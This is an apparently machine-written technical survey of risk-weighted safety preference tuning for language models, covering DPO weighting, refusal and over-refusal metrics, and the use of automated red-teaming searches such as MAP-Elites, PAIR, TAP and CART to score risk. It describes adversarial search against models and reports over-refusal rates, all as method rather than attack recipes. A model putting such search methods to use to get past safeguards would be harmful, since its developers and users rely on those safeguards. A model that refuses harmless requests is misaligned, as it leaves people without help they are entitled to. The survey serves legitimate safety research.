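# Risk-weighted training examples in safety preference tuning of language models

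## Preference tuning, refusals and the meaning of an example weight

Safety preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between a safer and a less safe answer to the same prompt. It comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions, and it is usually meant to make the model decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Most recipes give every comparison the same influence. Risk-weighted methods give more influence to comparisons where a failure would be more likely or more harmful, and some estimate that risk using an automated search for prompts that draw harmful answers. Researchers have not settled on a name for these methods and may call them reweighting, data selection, curricula or offsets, depending on the mechanism.

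### Preference pairs

Preference tuning trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Suppose the prompt is "My flatmate won't give me the wifi password. How do I get onto the network anyway?" The chosen answer declines to help bypass the password and suggests using a phone hotspot or talking to the flatmate. The rejected answer explains how to guess the password. The pair marks the first answer as better than the second but doesn't indicate whether either is good.

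Many safety studies use PKU-SafeRLHF (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from the outputs of Llama-family models. It holds 166,800 preference comparisons, along with safety labels for 265,000 question-and-answer pairs in 19 harm categories. The labels also grade severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and calls for professional or government intervention. Severe harm tends to affect whole groups and to require national or international resources. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) points out that the chosen answer in this dataset is often itself harmful, so "chosen" can mean only "less harmful".

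### From demonstrations to DPO

The simplest way to teach refusals is supervised fine-tuning, which needs no preference pairs. Each training example is a demonstration that pairs a prompt with one good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) uses this method for safety, relying only on making the desired refusal more probable on unsafe prompts. However, the demonstrations contain no examples of what to avoid.

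Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's comparisons of answers. A developer first trains a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that the reward model is expensive to train and that the reinforcement learning stage is often unstable.

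Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, reaches the same objective without the reward model. The derivation is short. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training. The best possible solution to the RLHF problem gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Turned around, this formula expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

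$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\bigl[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\bigr]$$

The last term contains a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But the standard model of human preference, the Bradley–Terry model, depends only on the difference between the rewards of two answers, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss for each pair $i$:

$$\ell_i=-\log\sigma(\beta m_i),\qquad m_i=s(y_w)-s(y_l),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

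Here $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to an answer. The shift $s(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since preference training began. The margin $m_i$ is how much more strongly the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how far the model has to move from the reference before the loss on a pair becomes small.

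At the first step the trained model and the reference are identical, so every margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes 1.39. The loss drops only to 0.63 with $\beta=0.1$, the value Kumar and colleagues use, but would drop to 0.22 with $\beta=1$.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of preference tuning for speech, notes that this margin can grow even when both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected one drops more. Safety tuning can therefore lower the loss without making the refusals in its data more likely, which is one reason researchers test the finished model's answers, not just the training loss.

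### Refusals, over-refusals and attack success

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to do what the prompt asks. Refusals tend to be formulaic. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize". But the opening words are not a reliable guide to the rest of the answer. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which a model refuses and then answers anyway, or mixes refusal and compliance. It counts an answer that offers only an alternative to the request as a full refusal. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses the same three classes for a newer set of 580 prompts.

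Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. XSTest measures it with 250 safe prompts that use words also found in unsafe ones, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill time at an airport, and includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 at that time fully refused 6.4%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the pattern to lexical overfitting, which is excessive sensitivity to particular words. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the test. Kumar and colleagues ran it on their safety-tuned models in 2026.

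The standard measure on the harmful side is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts in a test set that draw a harmful answer. Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, write it as

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl(1-\omega(\pi(p))\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the set of attack prompts, $\pi(p)$ is the model's answer to prompt $p$, and $\omega$ is the verdict of a judge: 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one. The judge is usually another model, in their case Llama Guard 3.

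A model that replies "I can't help with that" to everything has an attack success rate of 0%, the best possible score, because the judge returns 1 each time and every term in the sum is 0. Röttger and colleagues describe such a model as perfectly harmless and completely useless. A model can come close to this score without any safety training. When Qi and colleagues forced an untuned Llama-2-7B to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers on HEx-PHI fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. At the opposite extreme, a model that complies with everything scores perfectly on the safe prompts in XSTest.

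A method that emphasises risky examples needs at least two evaluation results, one on harmful prompts and one on harmless ones. Some reinforcement learning methods account for both kinds of prompt in the training objective. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which concerns models that read images as well as text, sets one ceiling on harmful help and a separate ceiling on refusals of benign prompts. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), an answer to a benign prompt cannot earn a high reward through safety alone. Plain DPO on safety pairs has no comparable way to limit refusals of harmless prompts unless the data also includes such prompts with helpful chosen answers.

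The attack success rate has further weaknesses as a measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first attack had 392 tries at each prompt and the second had one. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 tries, so much of the gap could come from the number of tries. The judge's errors can also distort the comparison. In one of the paper's examples, two systems both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right in 80% of cases on each, yet the expected scores are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems. A comparison between weighted and unweighted training therefore needs the same prompts and the same number of tries on both sides, and a judge whose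 errors do not depend on which model wrote the answer.

### The weighted loss

Standard safety tuning draws pairs at random and adds up their losses. The weighted version multiplies each one by a factor first:

$$L_w(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i$$

$N$ is the number of pairs and $w_i\ge 0$ is the example weight of pair $i$. If all weights equal 1, this is ordinary DPO. Doubling every weight only rescales the loss, so the emphasis on each pair depends on its weight relative to the others. Some implementations fix the overall scale by dividing by the sum of the weights, as *PVminerLLM2* (2026) does in a system for extracting information from patients' messages. Lowering the weights of some pairs also raises the relative weight of the rest. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, do this on datasets where the preferred answer often scores worse than the rejected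 one on a separate criterion, such as length or correctness. They give the conflicting pairs, which make up 71% of one set of mathematics pairs, weights below 1 and leave the rest at 1.

An example's weight may be fixed before training or may depend on the model's current state. If it depends on the model, the training code has to treat it as a constant at each step. Otherwise the model could reduce its loss by shrinking the example weights, without learning anything from the pairs.

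Two other mechanisms are easy to confuse with an example weight. DPO already makes larger updates for pairs that the model ranks wrongly, so equal example weights do not produce equal updates. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) weights the chosen and rejected answers within each pair separately to balance them. It does not give more dangerous pairs more weight.

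### Five ways to emphasise a risky example

Multiplying an example's loss is one way to give it more influence. A developer can also sample risky pairs more often, keep only the risky pairs, change the order of the pairs, or require a larger margin on some of them.

This example uses three prompts, each with a pair of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The first prompt asks for a mocking birthday card for a colleague, the second is the wifi request from above, and the third asks which cleaning products to mix for extra strength. A careless answer to the third could lead someone to make a toxic gas. Suppose the prompts have risk scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, where a risk score combines how likely the model is to fail with how bad the failure would be. The training budget is 300 draws, and each draw uses one pair once.

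| Method | Birthday card (risk 0.1) | Wifi (risk 0.3) | Cleaning products (risk 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 100 draws, weight 1 | 100 draws, weight 1 | 100 draws, weight 1 |
| Multiply the loss | 100 draws, weight 0.3 | 100 draws, weight 0.9 | 100 draws, weight 1.8 |
| Sample more often | 30 draws, weight 1 | 90 draws, weight 1 | 180 draws, weight 1 |
| Keep only risk above 0.2 | none | 150 draws, weight 1 | 150 draws, weight 1 |
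| Change the order | draws 1–100 | draws 101–200 | draws 201–300 |
| Require a larger margin | 100 draws, offset 0.2 | 100 draws, offset 0.6 | 100 draws, offset 1.2 |

The weights in the second row are the risk scores divided by their average, which keeps the mean weight at 1. In theory, multiplying and resampling are then equivalent, and both give the cleaning-products pair 60% of the total emphasis. In actual training, their results can differ. In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) observe that resampling tends to do better when the model learns from small random batches, and explain this by analyzing simple cases. Resampling takes many steps of ordinary size, while multiplication takes fewer, larger ones. Their experiments cover regression, classification and a reinforcement learning task, so it is an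 open question whether the advantage carries over to DPO on a large language model.

Keeping only the risky pairs is the crudest option. It gives every pair below a threshold a weight of zero and every pair above it the same weight. In the example, the wifi and cleaning products pairs count equally, although one has twice the risk of the other, and the only pair about mockery is dropped. Zhao and colleagues object that filtering can throw away critical information, and Liu and Yan that it can discard much of a dataset.

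Changing the order of examples changes when each one is drawn but not how often, at least in the simple version shown here. Kumar and colleagues train on easy pairs first and hard pairs later. They count a pair as hard when the untuned model's own answer resembles the unsafe answer more than the safe one, a measure that ignores how severe the harm would be. Their full method also changes how often pairs are drawn. Each stage starts with its easiest pairs and gradually adds harder ones, so the easy pairs are available longer and drawn more often. If the hard pairs are the risky ones, this works against risk weighting within a stage, even though the overall order puts the riskiest pairs last.

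The larger margin changes what counts as finished. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number $\Delta_i$ inside the loss:

$$\ell_i^{\text{offset}}=-\log\sigma(\beta m_i-\Delta_i)$$

An offset of zero gives plain DPO. Amini and colleagues let the offset grow with the gap in quality between the two answers, and name harmful or toxic content as a case where people have a strong preference. The table instead sets the offset to twice the risk score. To compare the offset with multiplication, suppose training has brought $\beta m_i$ to 1.2 on all three pairs. Each pair then has a loss of 0.26 under plain DPO. Multiplication raises the cleaning-products loss to 0.47. The offset raises it to 0.69, the plain DPO loss for a pair before training, and the birthday-card loss to only 0.31. SafeDPO, as *BSO* (2026) describes it, first swaps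 the two answers in any pair whose preferred answer is unsafe and whose other answer is safe, then also adds a safety margin to the loss.

Developers can combine these mechanisms. Liu and Yan, for instance, set fixed weights before training and shift the margins while it runs.

### Where the idea comes from

Risk weighting has three sources. Hard-example mining comes from computer vision, where engineers retrained detectors on the images that the detectors had got wrong. Importance weighting comes from statistics, where each member of a group that is underrepresented in a sample counts for more. The third source is red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. Alami and colleagues report that Meta had people search for prompts that made Llama 2 misbehave and turned the results into fine-tuning data. A later method, MART, automated the search by training an attacking model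 and a target model in alternation, and four rounds cut the target's rate of violations by up to 84.7%. Feeding failures back in this way is already a crude form of risk weighting, because it adds examples only where the model fails.

Equal weighting, from which all these methods depart, is itself a choice rather than a neutral default. If a dataset has 900 pairs about insults and 100 about poisons, and every pair has a weight of 1, insults make up 90% of the loss at the start of training because of how someone assembled the data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, most of the prompts came from language models, which Ji and colleagues prompted separately for each harm category. The resulting category counts need not match how often users ask for such things or how much damage an answer would do. Evaluation can also give larger categories more weight, as when Alami and colleagues average their safety scores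 over categories in proportion to the number of prompts in each.

Other methods adjust for how common each kind of example is. *DT-Guard* (2026), which trains a classifier to screen for unsafe content, samples by risk category so that common types such as discrimination do not crowd out rare ones. PVminerLLM2 weights each example by the inverse frequency of its rarest label. In the imaginary dataset, that rule would give each poison pair nine times the weight of an insult pair, so the two categories would have equal shares of the loss. These weights would still reflect only how rare a category is in the data, and a rare kind of request can be trivial. To weight by danger, a developer has to estimate the danger of each example separately.

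## How adversarial search yields a risk score

An adversarial search produces a record of prompts on which the target model (the model under test, which the developer will later train) gave harmful answers. Turning that record into a risk score for a training example takes several steps, each of which can introduce error.

### From a seed prompt to an example weight

A search usually starts from seed prompts. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, collect seeds in six categories of failure and have a language model write variations on them. A set of detectors scores each of the target model's answers. The system keeps prompts that expose a stronger or newer failure, discards near-copies and varies the rest again.

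In *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a Challenger model writes prompts, a Target model answers them and a Judge model rates the outcome. CART stores every result and uses the record to choose what to test next. To pick a risk category, it draws a random number for each one from a Beta$(f+1,\,n-f+1)$ distribution, where $n$ is the number of tests so far in that category and $f$ the number of failures, and takes the category with the highest number. The draws are around 0.5 for a category with 10 failures in 20 tests, around 0.05 for one with no failures in 20 tests, and anywhere from 0 to 1 for an untested one. Most tests therefore go to categories with known weaknesses, but those with little evidence are still tested sometimes.

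For example, a search might start with the question about which cleaning products to mix for extra strength. The system writes four versions that differ in setting, language and length, and the target model answers each one 50 times. The judge labels 4 of the 200 answers harmful, a rate of 2%. The archive stores the prompts, answers and verdicts. If the developer rates the possible harm at 4 on a five-point scale, the risk score is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08. The developer then makes a preference pair from a newly written safe answer, marked as chosen, and one of the four harmful answers, marked as rejected. The pair's example weight is 0.08 divided by the average risk score of all the pairs.

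*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a method that uses search scores directly in DPO to train the attack generator, rather than the target model. Each pair holds two attempts to attack the same task, and the loss gives more weight to pairs whose scores are further apart. The method drops pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.1, because a near-tie gives an unreliable label.

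### Repeated sampling, tree search and MAP-Elites

The simplest procedure is to sample many answers from the target model for each prompt on a fixed list and count the harmful ones. This repeated sampling estimates how often each prompt produces a harmful answer, but it can't discover harmful behavior on prompts outside the list.

A tree search starts from one prompt and branches into revised versions. The program scores the target model's answers, extends the promising branches and abandons the others. *COMPASS* (2026) uses a variant called Monte Carlo tree search to produce safety training data for AI agents that search for information. It records how often the search has visited each branch and the branch's estimated value, and another model rates how severe the resulting answers are. Branch values are not failure rates, because the program keeps returning to branches that make the target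 fail. The average over the whole tree therefore tends to overstate how often the target fails on prompts like the first one.

A search guided by harmfulness alone can also keep selecting one effective family of attacks, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Quality-diversity search rewards variety as well as success. In its best-known form, MAP-Elites, the developer defines a grid whose cells represent different kinds of prompt or failure. The program changes a stored prompt, tests the new version and assigns it to a cell. The new prompt replaces the one already in that cell if it scores higher. At the end, each filled cell holds the highest-scoring prompt found for that kind, called an elite.

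Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, compared these approaches, giving each 15,000 queries. They sorted prompts into a grid of 625 cells by how indirectly a prompt makes its request and how much authority the speaker claims. Two judge models rated each answer in ten harm categories, and the highest rating, between 0 and 1, became the prompt's score. A cell counted as failing if its score was above 0.5. The table gives the share of the grid that each method filled and the number of failing cells. PAIR refines a prompt over several rounds, and TAP is a tree search.

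| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.3% filled, 30 failing | 0.8% filled, 3 failing | 9.0% filled, 0 failing |
| TAP | 41.8% filled, 255 failing | 25.6% filled, 68 failing | 30.1% filled, 0 failing |
| PAIR | 61.4% filled, 291 failing | 63.2% filled, 73 failing | 58.6% filled, 0 failing |
| MAP-Elites | 63.0% filled, 370 failing | 36.3% filled, 146 failing | 72.3% filled, 0 failing |

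MAP-Elites found the most failing cells on both models that had any. On GPT-OSS-20B it found twice as many as PAIR while filling far fewer cells, so the filled share is a poor guide to risk. The zeros for GPT-5-Mini depend heavily on the threshold. Its highest score was exactly 0.50 and its average in the MAP-Elites run was 0.47, so many of its cells would have counted as failures under a slightly lower threshold. For a fifth method, a gradient-based attack, Munshi and colleagues report inconsistent figures for Llama-3-8B, with 173 failing cells but a filled share that amounts to only 45 cells.

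Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, distinguish the cells that a search has visited from those where it has found a failure. Even in a failing cell, the elite gives only a lower bound on severity, since a longer search might find something worse. To test how much safety high coverage can guarantee, they used an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities. After 2,000 evaluations, the search had covered 96% of the cells. When they treated every covered cell as almost perfectly repaired, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the original maximum severity. High coverage can therefore limit the average severity without limiting the severity of the worst missed cell.

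A well-filled grid can also hold nearly identical prompts. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies MAP-Elites to AI agents with a 64-cell archive, therefore measures the variety of actions, wording and meaning separately. In risk weighting, near-duplicates in several cells would multiply the influence of one weakness, and any kind of failure the grid leaves out would get no weight.

### Probability, severity and composite scores

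The basic risk score is the probability of failure times its severity:

$$r_i=p_i\,s_i$$

The risk score of prompt $i$ is $r_i = p_i s_i$, where $p_i$ is the fraction of responses that are harmful and $s_i$ is the severity of the harm. If severity is measured in units of actual damage, $r_i$ is the expected damage each time someone sends the prompt. But most severity scales only rank harms, and the order of the scores can depend on the numbers assigned to the ranks. Suppose one prompt draws a minor harm 30% of the time and another draws a severe harm 2% of the time. If minor, moderate and severe count as 1, 2 and 3, the scores are 0.30 and 0.06. If they count as 1, 10 and 100, the scores are 0.30 and 2.0, so the second prompt now ranks as riskier.

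Some systems add further criteria. Wei and colleagues rank findings by severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Novelty helps an auditor who wants to see new kinds of failure, but it has no direct bearing on how much damage an answer could do. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted sum in their experiments:

$$\text{risk}=0.35\,S+0.25\,B+0.20\,R+0.20\,(5C)$$

The Judge rates severity $S$, reach $B$ (how widely the harm could spread) and reproducibility $R$ from 1 to 5, and its own confidence $C$ from 0 to 1. Anything the Judge does not count as a failure scores 0. The weights are adjustable, and Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting severity more heavily for a consumer product and reach more heavily for a company's internal system.

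How often a failure occurs affects CART's sum much less than it affects probability times severity. A failure with the highest severity, reach and confidence but the lowest reproducibility scores 1.75 + 1.25 + 0.20 + 1.00 = 4.2 out of 5, just enough for CART's top priority class. Raising reproducibility from the lowest to the highest rating lifts the score only to 5.0. In the product formula, raising a harmful rate from 1% to 50% would multiply the score by 50. CART's formula works for ordering findings for review, because a reviewer should look at a catastrophic failure even if it rarely recurs. Used to weight training examples, it would give rare failures almost the same emphasis as frequent ones. The sum also includes confidence, which describes the evidence rather than the harm. A trivial failure rated 1 on the other three factors rises from 0.8 to 1.8 if the Judge goes from completely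 unsure to certain.

Zhang and colleagues propose using CART's findings as training data in future work, but only after removing duplicates, checking where each prompt came from, and having people or several judges review the results.

### Adaptive search against fixed test sets

Searches that adapt to the target find more failures than fixed prompts do. On GPT-OSS-20B, Wei and colleagues confirmed 47 failures with their system, compared with 23 with an existing automated attack, 18 with templates and 12 with manual testing. Each method had the same query budget.

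Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran MAP-Elites against four generations of Google's Gemma models. Fixed prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded 4.6% to 11.3% of the time, depending on the model. In the evolved archives, average success rates were between 12.3% and 33.7%. The two ranges are not directly comparable because the second covers only selected prompts. Each search ran 200 rounds of 50 prompts and kept the best in each cell, at most 288 in total.

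Zhang and colleagues tested one target, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven Challengers and seven Judges. Replaying fixed prompts gave failure rates of 0% to 5.5%, depending on the Judge. The 49 adaptive runs gave rates from 8.1% to 77.0%. These rates depended mostly on the Challenger, which accounted for 73.9% of the variation between runs. The Judge accounted for 5.6% and the particular pairing for the rest.

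Longer runs did not remove this dependence. With GPT-5.5 as Challenger, the cumulative failure rates moved by at most 1.5 percentage points between 225 and 285 cases, but they settled anywhere from 27.7% to 77.0%, depending on the Judge. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a harm rate is a joint property of the model, procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method. Changing any of the last four can change the rate while the model stays the same.

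### Why ranking favours overestimated prompts

Even with one fixed procedure, a harmful rate is only an estimate. Suppose a developer samples 64 answers to a prompt, as one study does to rank its prompts, and the judge labels one of them harmful. The estimated rate is 1/64, or 1.6%, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 0.3% to 8.3%. Measuring a rate near 1.6% to within half a percentage point would take about 2,400 answers.

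A prompt that produces no harmful answers in 64 samples gets an estimated rate of zero, but a prompt with a true rate of 4.6% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Larger samples give a tighter upper limit on the true rate. Kaur calculates a limit of 0.57% after 520 independent tries with no failures.

Prompts from the same template complicate this because their results tend to be correlated. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of results by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. For example, 500 results in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as 263 independent ones.

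These errors do not average out when a developer ranks prompts by score. If 1,000 prompts all have a true harmful rate of 2% and the developer samples 64 answers to each, about 39 prompts will show four or more harmful answers by chance, an apparent rate of at least 6.25%. About 274 will show none. If the developer sets weights in proportion to the observed rates, those 39 prompts get weights above 3 and the 274 get 0, although every prompt should have a weight of 1. Keeping only the top-ranked prompts would be worse, since the selected set would consist entirely of overestimates. The same problem occurs inside each cell of MAP-Elites if it scores prompts on single random answers, because the highest score it keeps may be partly due to luck.

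The simplest check is to sample fresh answers to the selected prompts, without reusing the answers that got them selected. Another remedy is to pull each estimate toward the average for the whole set. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, provide the statistical model for this. They describe the true rates across a set of requests by a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution, and fit it to the counts of failures in a way that allows for noise. After $k$ failures in $n$ tries, the corrected estimate for one prompt is

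$$\hat p=\frac{k+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

For instance, Beta(1, 49) has an average of 2%. Under that distribution, a prompt with 4 failures in 64 tries gets an estimate of 4.4% instead of 6.3%, and one with no failures gets 0.9% instead of 0.

Feng and colleagues used the fitted distribution to forecast failures, not to weight training examples. They used 100 tries at each of 159 requests to predict the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 tries. Treating the observed rates as exact gave an average error of 12.04 percentage points, because it meant assuming that any request with no failures in the first 100 tries would never fail. Their method reduced the error to 1.66 points.

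### How scores depend on search effort

Some archives record only that a prompt family has failed at least once. Such a record, like an attack success rate, depends on the number of tries. For a family that fails 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 50 independent tries is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50}\approx 0.64$$

The table shows the same calculation for other rates and budgets.

| True failure rate | 10 tries | 50 tries | 1,000 tries |
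|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 89% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With 1,000 tries, a family that fails 2% of the time and one that fails 20% of the time will almost certainly both enter the archive as failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) states that an input that produces a failure does not establish how often the failure occurs. A reproducible failure does show that the model can produce the answer, a possibility that a test with no failures cannot rule out.

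A developer cannot simply run this calculation backwards on the log of an adaptive search, because the formula assumes independent tries and an adaptive search bases each prompt on earlier results. Kaur counts an expert who sends a hundred probes, adjusting each one based on the result of the last, as having run one trial. Another independent trial requires restarting the whole procedure from scratch.

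The number of tries can also change which risk looks larger. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to a prompt's spelling and capitals succeeded less often on the first try than a trained attack did. By 15 tries the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 tries they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, against 75.2% for the trained attack. An adaptive search gives some kinds of prompt many more tries than others. In one 99-round CART run, 58 of the 87 tests after the initial scan went to the two weakest categories, so those categories also had more chances to produce a high score.

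Even with equal budgets, success rates can vary by chance from one search to the next. Mitra ran each search three times with different random seeds. The success rate for cybercrime prompts on Gemma 2 was 11.1% in one run, 80.6% in another and 50.0% in the third. A developer who set that category's weight from a single run could have chosen a value seven times as large as one based on another run.

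### How scores go stale

A risk score describes the model that the search tested. Mitra replayed each Gemma archive on the other three generations, and on average only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts led to harmful answers. The models ran at temperature 0, which removes most random variation between answers, so chance explains little of the drop.

Successive checkpoints in one training run differ far less than different generations of a model, so scores probably become outdated more slowly during fine-tuning, but they still become outdated. After training has fixed a failure, that failure still gets emphasis because of its old score. Training can also make the model worse on prompts that scored zero, and Shihab and Afrin include a term for this spillover in their guarantees. They count a cell as repaired only after a fresh search, even if training included an example from it.

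Updating the scores takes a lot of compute. Rescoring 10,000 prompts with 64 answers each means generating and judging 640,000 answers. A developer who updates less often uses less compute but trains on older estimates.

### Searched risk and risk in use

Expected harm in actual use depends on a third quantity, the frequency $q_i$ with which people send each prompt:

$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_i q_i\,p_i\,s_i$$

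An adversarial search can estimate how often a prompt causes a failure ($p_i$) and how severe the failure is ($s_i$), but not how often users send the prompt ($q_i$). Suppose prompt A fails 40% of the time and appears once in a million requests, while prompt B fails 0.5% of the time and appears 2,000 times in a million. If the failures are equally severe, a risk score based on the search alone gives A 80 times the weight of B. But in a million requests, A causes 0.4 harmful answers on average and B causes 10.

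Kaur compared prompts from two standard safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary chatbot use, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

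*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests building test sets from past usage or small trial releases, which would make the prompt frequencies more realistic. The forecasts then assume that future users will resemble past ones. This assumption is weakest for deliberate misuse, because a new prompt can become common soon after someone publishes it. A developer who mainly fears determined attackers therefore has a reason to weight examples by the risk found through adversarial search, even without frequencies. A developer who wants fewer harmful answers in everyday use also needs to estimate the frequencies $q_i$.

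## What weighting does to the training objective

How much a pair changes the model depends on both the pair's weight and how well the model already ranks its two answers. The same weight can therefore have a large effect at the start of training and almost none later.

### The gradient of the weighted DPO loss

Training moves the model's parameters in small steps against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Write $u_i=\beta m_i$ for the scaled margin of pair $i$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(u)$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, and the reference model is frozen, so the chain rule gives

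$$\nabla_\theta L_w=-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\sigma(-u_i)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the direction that makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor $w_i\,\sigma(-u_i)$ sets how strongly pair $i$ moves the model in that direction. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same form with one weight for each group of pairs.

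Even with equal weights, the push varies between pairs. It is close to 1 for a pair the model ranks incorrectly by a wide margin, 0.5 for a pair it has not yet learned anything about, and close to 0 for a pair it ranks correctly by a wide margin. The table shows three pairs at the same point in training.

| Pair | Scaled margin $u$ | $\sigma(-u)$ | Weight | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
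| Learned | 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Wrongly ranked | −2 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.88 |

The learned pair needs a weight of 4 to match the fresh pair with a weight of 1, and a weight of about 7.4 to match the wrongly ranked pair.

Every pair's DPO margin starts at 0, so the factor that scales each pair's gradient is at first exactly proportional to the pair's weight. Heavily weighted pairs then tend to gain margin faster, which shrinks their scaling factors faster, so DPO partly undoes the developer's weighting as training goes on. Pairs with equal scaling factors also may not change the model equally, because the difference between the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities is larger for some pairs than for others.

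### Weighting the loss or sampling more often

A developer can apply the same emphasis by drawing risky pairs more often. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe weighting and resampling as two ways to estimate an average over one population from samples of another. Suppose the weights average 1, and let $g_i$ be the unweighted gradient of pair $i$. Drawing pairs uniformly and multiplying each gradient by $w_i$ gives the same average step as drawing pair $i$ with probability $w_i/N$ and leaving its gradient alone:

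$$\frac1N\sum_i w_i g_i=\sum_i\frac{w_i}{N}\,g_i$$

Individual steps vary around this average by different amounts under weighting and sampling. The mean squared step length is the average of $w_i^2\lVert g_i\rVert^2$ with weighting and the average of $w_i\lVert g_i\rVert^2$ with sampling. Because both methods have the same average step, the one with the larger mean squared step length also has the larger variance.

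In the birthday card, wifi and cleaning products example, the weights are 0.3, 0.9 and 1.8. If all three gradients have length 1, the mean squared gradient length is 1.38 with weighting and 1 with sampling, so sampling is less noisy.

The order can reverse later in training. If the weights 1, 4 and 1 from the table above are rescaled to average 1, and the three brackets have the same length, the mean square is 73% higher with sampling than with weighting. Sampling mostly draws the learned pair, which has a tiny gradient, and only occasionally draws the wrongly ranked pair, which causes a large jump. A developer who samples by risk may therefore get noisier training once the model has learned the risky pairs.

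### When the model can fit every pair

Weights change the final model only if it cannot improve on one pair without getting worse on another. A small model often has to make this trade-off, and the weights determine which pairs it fits better. A large language model may be able to rank every training pair correctly, in which case the weights have much less effect.

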